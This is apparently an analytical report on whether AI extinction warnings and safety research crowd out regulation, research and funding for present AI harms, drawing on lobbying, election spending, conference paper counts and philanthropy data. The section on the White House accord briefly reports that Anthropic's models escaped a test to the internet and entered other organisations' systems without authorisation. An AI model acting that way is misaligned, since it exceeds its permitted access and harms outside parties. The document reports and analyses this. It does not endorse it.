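Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, and in October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Gebru thinks companies use fear to escape rules, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic uses it to obtain rules that will burden its competitors. SB 53's main duties fall on large developers, including Anthropic, so the law would be an odd way to burden start-ups.

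### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

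The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, about 11 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's campaign filings, shows that it spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, nearly all of it against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress.

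Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the risks of the most advanced models, so he would have been a strange person for the network's donors to single out if they had wanted legislators to concentrate on catastrophe. They seem to dislike both catastrophic-risk rules and consumer protections, since the state laws they want to override include both. Particle News, an aggregator, reports that AI groups' advertisements in the primaries largely left out AI and focused on immigration, Trump and health care. A group that thought fear of extinction would make voters more lenient towards AI companies would have had a reason to mention it.

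A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the network (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. So the company most closely associated with warnings of extinction has funded a campaign for tighter regulation of its own industry. It isn't trying to avoid rules altogether, though it may expect to benefit from the ones it favours.

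The charge fits OpenAI better than the rest of the industry. Altman has warned of extinction, OpenAI has opposed or tried to soften binding rules, and its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the campaign against state laws. But the link between the warnings and the lobbying is an inference, and Brockman donated his own money rather than the company's.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on the most advanced models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and put an independent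 board committee in charge of all of this.

This is the closest match in the record to what Gebru describes. It came three weeks into a surge of warnings about extinction. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, but Mascellino does not report that it covers discrimination, fraud or harm to children. It creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

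It is much less clear that the warnings caused the government to settle for self-policing. Trump had rescinded Biden's order on AI in January 2025, when existential risk was losing prominence, so he might well have preferred a voluntary agreement even without them. Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures, some of which had already affected outsiders. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A promise to prevent such intrusions deals with a present problem as well as a future one.

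The signatories and the White House also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which seemed to suggest that nothing more was necessary. The accord did not protect anyone from existing law either, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI about two weeks later.

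### Do lawmakers respond as companies intend?

Companies have had some success in Washington, but it doesn't seem to depend on fear of extinction. In early September 2026 the federal government filed a statement in a copyright case supporting the view that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), by a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight such cases, dates the filing to the week before the surge of gloomy messages from AI company workers, so the government had already taken the companies' side on a present harm. The companies still face many claims under existing law, including 142 copyright suits over AI in the United States by Butterick's count.

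Attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, according to NOTUS. Meanwhile, states passed laws on both catastrophic risk and chatbots.

The election results were no better for the industry. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

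Leading the Future's success in the other races is weak evidence that its money changed the results. The group modelled itself on Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners may earn their gratitude even if the money doesn't affect the result.

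The warnings may even have hurt the companies. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, talk of extinction has added to the public anger that legislators must now respond to.

### People with no product to sell

Defenders of the warnings point out that many people who give them have nothing to gain. Hinton left Google to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", which is hard to see as advertising for either company. The academics who signed the 2023 statement mostly had no AI company to protect.

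This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are only marketing, but it does not settle whether companies make use of them. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that two groups supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays: Baptists, who sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who made money because they had no legal competition that day. An AI company could similarly cite Hinton when asking for a voluntary agreement, whatever Hinton wants. Ball adds that journalists tend to assume the people who build AI must know best. A resignation letter can strengthen that assumption even when it attacks them.

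Swoboda and colleagues also argue that using extinction as a distraction would be risky for a company, because it would probably make the public and policymakers more worried about AI and lead to more regulation. The magazine Current Affairs, for example, ran an article headlined "If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist". Public Citizen and the other nonprofits that want a court to halt the most advanced models quote company leaders' own warnings to support their case.

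Critics can reply that it matters which kind of regulation the warnings lead to. A company might accept the risk of strict rules in ten years if that helps it avoid paying damages this year, particularly if it expects to help write the rules. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Swoboda and colleagues summarise, suggests that talking about existential risk also makes companies look concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them over the harms they already cause. That reputation could be worth having even if the warnings also bring some regulation. But this reply works only if the rules are mild or late, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed within three years of the statement on extinction.

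### Motives and effects

Arguing about whether executives mean what they say can distract from the question of whether talk of extinction displaces other work. Suppose a scientist with no financial interest tells a state senate committee that AI could help someone start a pandemic. The committee spends the spring on that subject and drops a hearing on software that rejects job applicants unfairly. The companies that sell the software benefit, even though nobody intended to protect them. Ball thinks something similar has happened inside the industry, whose leaders have described themselves as dangerous geniuses so persuasively that they now seem to believe it.

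A company can also try to use talk of extinction to avoid regulation and fail. An executive might warn of extinction to distract senators from the risks chatbots may pose to children, but the senators might decide that a company with such a dangerous product needs more oversight in every area. Emails proving this intent would be a scandal and might matter in court, but they would not show that children lost any protection.

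Internal documents could establish a motive, as they did when courts forced tobacco companies to disclose what they knew about smoking. To establish an effect, a critic would have to identify a rule on present harms that failed, or was delayed or weakened, because lawmakers were thinking about extinction. AB 1064 failed, but its opponents had other arguments against it.

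## Does research on AI safety draw researchers away from other topics?

A researcher who spends a year making chatbots harder to misuse cannot spend the same year on biased hiring software, but someone else may work on it, and new researchers arrive every year. Conference papers give the fullest record of which topics researchers have worked on, because computer scientists publish much of their best work at a handful of annual conferences.

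### Safety and ethics papers since 2020

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Three of the conferences specialise in AI's ethical and social effects. The other seven, which Silva and Oduro call mainstream, cover machine learning or language processing in general.

| Accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
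| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Neither | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| Total | 6,946 | 20,160 |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics papers' share of the total rose slightly, staying at roughly 5% to 7% throughout. Only the share of papers about neither ethics nor safety shrank.

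These numbers are hard to reconcile with full crowding out of ethics. If each of the 1,248 safety papers added since 2020 had replaced an ethics paper, ethics would otherwise have reached 2,461 papers in 2025, almost eight times its 2020 level. A smaller effect is more plausible. If ethics would otherwise have stood at 7% in 2025, the top of its range, the conferences would have accepted about 1,411 ethics papers, 198 more than they did. The displacement rate would then be 0.16 if safety caused the whole shortfall.

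The mainstream conferences offer critics stronger evidence. Ethics made up only 4.2% of their papers in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. Silva and Oduro's other figures imply that the ethics share averaged about 3% in 2020–22 and nearly 5% in 2023–24. It then fell in 2025, when the number of safety papers more than doubled, from 580 to 1,282. Crowding out would produce that pattern, but so would an ordinary bad year for ethics research, and the number of ethics papers at these conferences still rose.

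### How reliable are the counts?

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified every paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro instructed it to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, and this first pass kept 8,374 papers. A later version of the model then reviewed those papers with more detailed instructions and classified the ethical or safety concern in each as a main goal or a side note. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

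To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage and on 85% of those at the second. But about 77% of papers pass the second stage, so even two careless coders would often agree there. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. Among the 30 first-stage disagreements, the original labels were right in only 12, and the other 18 were all papers that the original model should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both may have made the same mistake. Errors like these could noticeably change the count for a single year, but they could hardly produce a 38-fold rise.

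The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which classified papers from many of the same conferences. Of the papers in both datasets, Roytburg and Miller labeled 1,882 as safety, but only 27% of those met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Silva and Oduro labeled most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as ethics.

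Even with better labels, the counts wouldn't show whether safety research draws researchers away from other topics. They track papers rather than people, so they don't show whether someone who wrote a safety paper used to study bias. They also include only accepted papers, so a drop in ethics papers would look the same whether reviewers had become less willing to accept them or researchers had stopped submitting them.

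### Most safety research is not about extinction

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with scheming and deception by AI systems, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (preventing a possibly hostile system from doing damage). Even if all 28 had replaced ethics papers, less than 1% of ethics research would have been lost over six years.

Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers belong to three other areas. In interpretability, researchers study what happens inside a model. In red-teaming, they attack a model to find its weaknesses, and in alignment training, they adjust it to behave as its makers intend. A company that sells a chatbot needs red-teaming and alignment training whether or not anyone fears extinction. Research on attacking or restraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro connect this growth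 with the spread of chat models. Over the same period, abstract theory about how highly capable agents would reason fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of safety papers, although the number of such papers barely changed, from about six to about eight.

The figure of 28 understates how much research the fear of extinction inspires. Some people study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive system before it does harm, and a classifier applied only to abstracts may miss that motive. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and company reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that safety researchers often release their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

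The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. The increase came soon after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, but also soon after ChatGPT gave thousands of researchers a new kind of system to attack and repair. Few of the papers are about catastrophe, and anyone who attributes the increase to talk of extinction has to explain why.

### Has safety overshadowed ethics?

Silva and Oduro believe that AI safety research has drawn researchers away from other topics, and their claim is about more than the number of papers. They argue that frontier developers, government institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks get tested, and that these tests affect which research can get funded and published. Most companies' safety frameworks set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination, though they found exceptions at Nvidia and Cohere.

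Their data support this argument's claim about what safety researchers study. Only 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, which assign most research on bias in language models to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem, so they also examined the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class. Only three describe the racial harm in terms of safety.

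This kind of overshadowing could do damage even if no ethics researcher changed topic. Several papers have found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models behave well, work badly for people who speak African American English. These papers presented their results as ethics, so the engineers who build the filters may never see the results if they read only safety research.

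Whether safety research has reduced the amount of research on racial harm is a separate question. Papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, about as fast as ethics papers as a whole. These figures are better evidence against crowding in. If interest in safety were increasing research on discrimination, some of the 2,182 safety papers should have dealt with discrimination.

### Two communities at the same conferences

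Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community. They mention the argument that attention to existential risk diverts talent and money from present harms, and suspect that this argument helps keep the communities apart, but they do not test it.

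If so few people work with both communities, safety is unlikely to be growing mainly by recruiting established ethics researchers. But researchers in the two fields can still compete for conference places and university posts, even if they never work together. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at mainstream conferences.

The separation is also less complete than the 83% suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by counting terms from a list of safety keywords and a list of ethics keywords. Among those with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. They also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of up to five collaborations could connect:

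| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each | 16.9% |

Chance alone would connect 21.5% of the mixed pairs, so there is a real gap between the communities. But an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from a safety researcher than from another ethics researcher. Ethics draws on law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science, and its researchers seem to be scattered rather than grouped together.

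Roytburg and Miller limited this network to people with more than one paper, which excluded 78% of the authors. That makes sense for studying collaboration, but it removes most newcomers. A doctoral student who chose to study jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) instead of biased hiring software would appear in their data as a safety author with no connection to ethics. If safety displaces ethics mainly through such choices, the two communities would look as separate as they do now.

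### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, and classified how each paper treats the other field. They put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Another 72 papers acknowledged the other field's concerns without fully combining them with their own, 59 tried to build something that served both fields, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. About 1.5% of ethics papers were attacks, compared with 0.3% of safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from ethics. The exact numbers are uncertain because a language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only weakly with the researchers' until they revisited the disputed papers, read its explanations and changed some of their own scores.

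Although they ignore each other, AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on many of the same problems. Both groups worry that nobody can explain a model's decisions, that benchmarks are misleading, that developers reveal too little about their data, and that people will misuse AI systems. They also share some methods, such as ways of learning what people value. But ethics researchers do almost all the work on facial recognition, software that manages workers, and people's ability to appeal against an automated decision, while safety researchers do almost all the work on AI systems that collude or improve themselves.

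The loss to society when someone moves from ethics to safety therefore depends on their subject. A specialist in explaining models' decisions could keep most of their research programme, although ethics researchers usually want explanations that help the person affected, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. If a specialist in appeals against automated decisions moved, probably nobody in safety would continue that work. A study that counted each move as the loss of one ethics researcher would overstate the harm of the first and might understate the harm of the second.

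### How easily do scientists change topic?

Scientists are generally reluctant to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of funding to persuade a scientist to work on even a marginally different topic. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a small change required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

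If AI researchers were equally hard to move, a few million dollars of safety grants would attract hardly anyone from ethics, but they are probably easier to move. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of new samples, whereas someone who measures bias in language models can test the same models for jailbreaks the following week. Myers also studied only the effect of money, and a person who becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone may change topic without being paid to.

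The further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have, according to *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Nature Asia reports that the team analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, and found that papers marking a large change of direction were harder to publish and were cited less. The pattern held across fields and career stages.

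An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty. *Become a better you* (2021) provides contrary evidence. It compares the early and late papers of individual scientists, and reports that those who changed direction most tended to gain most in citations. Both findings could be right, because a scientist who leaves a declining subject for a fashionable one might do better than before, yet worse than the specialists already there. Safety has recently been growing much faster than ethics, so an ethics researcher might reasonably expect to gain from moving to safety.

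Newcomers have less to give up, but they also face barriers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) describes an admissions penalty for doctoral applicants who want to change discipline. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the penalty.

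These barriers would make it much harder for a sociologist who studies policing software to move into technical safety research than for a computer scientist who studies fairness. If safety does draw people from ethics, technical ethics papers at mainstream conferences should decline first. The dip in 2025 fits this prediction, but one year is not enough to confirm it.

### What COVID-19 did to other research

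The pandemic shows how researchers can respond when a new subject becomes urgent for almost everyone. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Hill and colleagues, describes scientists in every field making large jumps to work on the virus, despite the usual penalty for such moves.

*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compared 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. It ranked medical topics by how often papers on them also dealt with COVID-19. Output on the most closely related topics rose about 6.5-fold, while output on unrelated topics fell by 10% to 12%. Publications from clinical trials on unrelated topics fell by 24%. Among the most closely related topics, the number of papers that acknowledged grants from before 2019 roughly tripled, so scientists were probably studying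 COVID-19 with money they had received for other work.

Competition from COVID-19 research is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Riccaboni and Verginer used the unrelated topics as their comparison group, so the fall of 10% to 12% in those topics is a simple difference between two years. Laboratories closed in 2020, and hospitals suspended trials. Journals also rushed papers on COVID-19 into print, which may have made other subjects seem to decline more than they did. *Collateral damage*, another study of publishing in the pandemic, reports that publication rates fell about as much outside medicine as within it. Far fewer historians and physicists than medical researchers switched to COVID-19 research, which suggests that the disruption itself caused a large part of the decline.

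In the leading medical journals, studies on COVID-19 did compete directly with other studies for space. Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics*, used the trend in 2019 to predict how many studies on other subjects nine journals would publish from February to December 2020. They expected 1,632 and found 1,344, which is 288 (18%) fewer. The journals published at most 1,022 studies on COVID-19 that year, so if the prediction was sound, the displacement rate was at least 0.28 studies on other subjects for each study on COVID-19.

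The journals differed greatly. Some, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, cut back on other subjects to make room for COVID-19 research, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* kept its output on other subjects about the same and published COVID-19 research on top. Raynaud and colleagues left a tenth journal, *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, out of the prediction because its pattern was so unusual. It more than doubled its weekly output of studies on other subjects. With it included, the team's totals imply that studies unrelated to COVID-19 rose from about 2,370 in 2019 to 2,930 in 2020 across all ten journals, even though several of them published fewer.

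Safety has been a much smaller disturbance for AI research, accounting for 6.4% of the conference papers in 2025, whereas COVID-19 accounted for 26% of the studies in those ten journals in 2020. The AI conferences have also been more like the journals that expanded.

### Losses hidden by a stable total

Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, counted 4,790 papers at the three leading software engineering conferences (ASE, ICSE and FSE). The share that were about AI or used it as a central method rose from 13% in 2018 to 55% in 2025. The table compares average yearly output in 2018–22 and 2023–25.

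| Conference | Change in AI papers per year | Change in other papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | +107.5 | +35.3 |
| ICSE | +68.5 | +17.7 |
| FSE | +31.2 | −37.6 |
| All three | +207.1 | +15.4 |

FSE lost more papers on other subjects than it gained on AI, although the totals suggest that AI papers were simply added to the rest. Papers that did not involve AI also declined in 12 of the field's 21 topics. Software design lost nearly six such papers a year and gained only 1.5 on AI, while test generation gained both kinds.

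FSE was also the only one of the three conferences that did not grow. This result and the one from the medical journals suggest that a new subject is more likely to displace others when the number of papers accepted stays about the same. Ethics may have held its share of AI papers partly because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If they stopped expanding while safety kept growing, ethics' share would be more likely to fall.

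Saghi and colleagues warn that they cannot establish displacement from their figures, because they don't know what researchers submitted or what share each conference rejected. Some people in the field are still convinced that it is happening. One respondent to a survey of software engineering researchers complained that low-quality AI work was "crowding out more meaningful research".

The steady total for AI ethics could hide similar losses in small topics. Its broad composition has changed little. Silva and Oduro found that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. But in six years the ten conferences accepted only 70 papers mainly about contesting automated decisions, 58 about labour and 27 about surveillance and policing. Losing five papers a year on surveillance and policing would eliminate the topic but change the 2025 ethics total by less than half a per cent.

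### The pull of AI as a whole

Many computer scientists change subject, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and identifies 918,862 occasions when a researcher's main area changed. Almost 54% of these moves were into AI. AI already makes up about half of the field, so a large share is to be expected, but it gained more researchers than it lost in every year studied.

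Mid-career, fairly well-established researchers were the most likely to move into AI, so a study of doctoral students' choices alone would miss many important moves. Lu and colleagues also found that research attention had become more concentrated. They measured how unevenly important keywords were spread across papers, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The score had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 within eight years.

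That narrowing began with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, about six years before warnings of extinction became front-page news. Lu and colleagues treat AI as a single area, so they cannot tell whether safety research has drawn people away from ethics. But their results suggest that many of the new safety researchers came from outside AI. A database specialist who starts studying jailbreaks, for example, leaves fewer people working on databases but does not reduce the number working on ethics.

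## Do money and careers shift from other problems to AI risk?

A computer scientist can switch from studying databases to studying jailbreaks without deciding that databases matter less. But a foundation with a fixed budget or a career-advice charity often has to rank problems openly, and choosing one means turning down another.

### Grants for work on present harms

In late 2023 Grunewald looked up what the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics, had given to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

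| Recipient | Foundation | 2019–2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.21M (2019), $0.20M (2020), $0.57M over 5 years (2021) | $1.33M over 3 years |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | none listed | $0.50M over 2 years |
| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30M (2021) | none listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20M over 2 years (2021) | $0.35M over 2 years |
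| DAIR | Ford | $1.00M over 3 years (2021) | $1.10M over 2 years |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00M over 2 years (2021) | none listed |

The two foundations committed about $3.1 million to these groups in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023, so their support neither collapsed nor grew much in the year of the extinction warnings. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, which may have been too soon after the warnings to reflect them. Buolamwini and Gebru were also unusually famous, and a less prominent group could have lost its funding without appearing in the table.

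Later pledges were much larger. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms, but gave no deadline. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and eight others launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security (including automated decisions about credit). Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first awards from the programme's pooled fund, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, government and the climate. Another $10 million is for an open call.

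It is hard to tell how much of the $500 million is new. The foundations also make grants through their own programmes, and might have funded some AI projects that way anyway. Still, the pledges grew during the years when critics feared the money would disappear.

### Are the donors the same people?

Work on catastrophic risk receives far more than Humanity AI's pledge, which averages $100 million a year. The donations listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other large donors include the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and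 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

None of the ten Humanity AI foundations is among the funders in Manifund's tables. Some of those funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, pass on money from donors they mostly do not name, so a few people may give to both causes. But Moskovitz's gifts to AI safety do not come out of Ford's budget. Unless the foundations change their priorities, money is unlikely to move directly from one group's causes to the other's.

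The totals also slightly overstate the contrast, because the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure and its programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological threats and cyberattacks.

Displacement could still happen through donors who have not yet chosen a cause. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, TNW reports. An engineer who has just become rich at Anthropic may have heard a great deal about extinction from her colleagues and very little about wrongful arrests. If she funds AI safety, DAIR loses money only if she would otherwise have given it to DAIR rather than spent it on herself. DAIR would not know about that loss, and it would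 not appear in Ford's accounts.

### Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

The claim that attention to AI risk crowds out work on dangers outside AI is harder to dismiss, because some donors and advisers do choose between the two. The clearest statement of it is still the Noema essay by Richards and his colleagues, who compared extinction by AI to a large asteroid strike. They argued that society spends relatively little on preventing a strike because one is improbable and a major effort would divert resources from more pressing problems such as climate change.

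Richards and his colleagues objected to ranking existential risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on it to stop. They expected plenty of warning, because an AI system would need automated mines, power stations and chip factories before it could do without people, and society could raise the priority of the danger as these appeared. Anyone who, like Christiano, sees a high risk of takeover within three years may doubt there would be time to react. Similarly, the comparison with asteroids justifies a low priority for AI only if extinction by AI is also very improbable, which is the point in dispute.

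### 80,000 Hours chooses AI

In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while continuing to advise people on many others. 80,000 Hours is influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time.

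The organisation gave three main reasons. It thought such AI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. And it thought that few people were working on the risks, so its readers could make a large difference. In the original announcement, the organisation wrote of AGI by 2030. It kept the strategy but later changed the date to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

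The organisation stopped nearly all its research into careers unrelated to AI and told readers not to expect new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. It also reduced its work on building the effective altruism community. It kept older articles online but promoted them less, and it set a higher standard for listing jobs in other fields on its job board. It acknowledged that the areas it was leaving would become "more neglected".

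This is real displacement, but the rate differed even within one small organisation. Each article its writers produced on another subject would have meant one fewer on AI, so the displacement rate for articles was close to 1. Listing jobs in other fields hardly interfered with finding jobs in AI, so the rate for job listings was close to 0.

It is less clear how much work on other problems has suffered. Other organisations, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, still advise people who want to do that work. 80,000 Hours itself still covers parts of biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks), because it counts a problem as relevant if AI makes it more dangerous. To measure the loss, a researcher would need to know which jobs 80,000 Hours' readers took before and after 2025, and which jobs similar people took without its advice.

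### A funder that supports several causes

Coefficient Giving is a better test of the argument in *Noema*, because it funds global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI safety. If concern about AI were taking money from a fixed budget, funding for those other causes should have shrunk. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity grants grew almost as fast, from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million by September 2026.

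Funding for other causes grew too. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation had increased its total giving by more than half, to over $1 billion in 2025. That implies an increase of at least $330 million, of which the AI commitments account for $183 million. The remaining $150 million or so went to everything else, although that includes work on AI policy.

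In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment for the year to programmes recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for highly cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's total grants for 2025 at $418 million.

AI was part of the reason for this increase. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that if transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that people need less health aid. A funder with a fixed pot for global health should therefore spend it sooner. This looks like crowding in over one year, but the same reasoning might not increase total spending over twenty years. Coefficient gave more weight to its expectation of much more money from Good Ventures (Moskovitz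 and Tuna's foundation) and other donors.

That expected money depends on what Coefficient calls "extremely volatile assets", and Berger's letter mentions the AI boom as a likely source of new philanthropy. The boom is therefore a confounder. It makes people worry more about AI and also gives donors more to spend, so giving to AI safety and global health could rise together even if each dollar for AI safety displaced some global health funding. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving called its increase a one-off surge and accepted that the future funding might be low or zero. If share prices fall, the causes it supports may have to compete much harder for money.

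Some competition between causes already exists. Berger wrote that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", and that enlarging existing grantees and creating new ones both take scarce staff time. In September the organisation said that staff time was the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. A grantmaker who moves from biosecurity to AI could therefore leave good biosecurity projects unfunded even when there is money for both.

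Concern about AI can also fund other work directly. Coefficient invests in some for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. According to Manifund, these donations could be worth several hundred million dollars by the end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain. BlueDot Impact, which began as an AI safety training organisation, now also makes grants for biosecurity.

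### Money that left for other reasons

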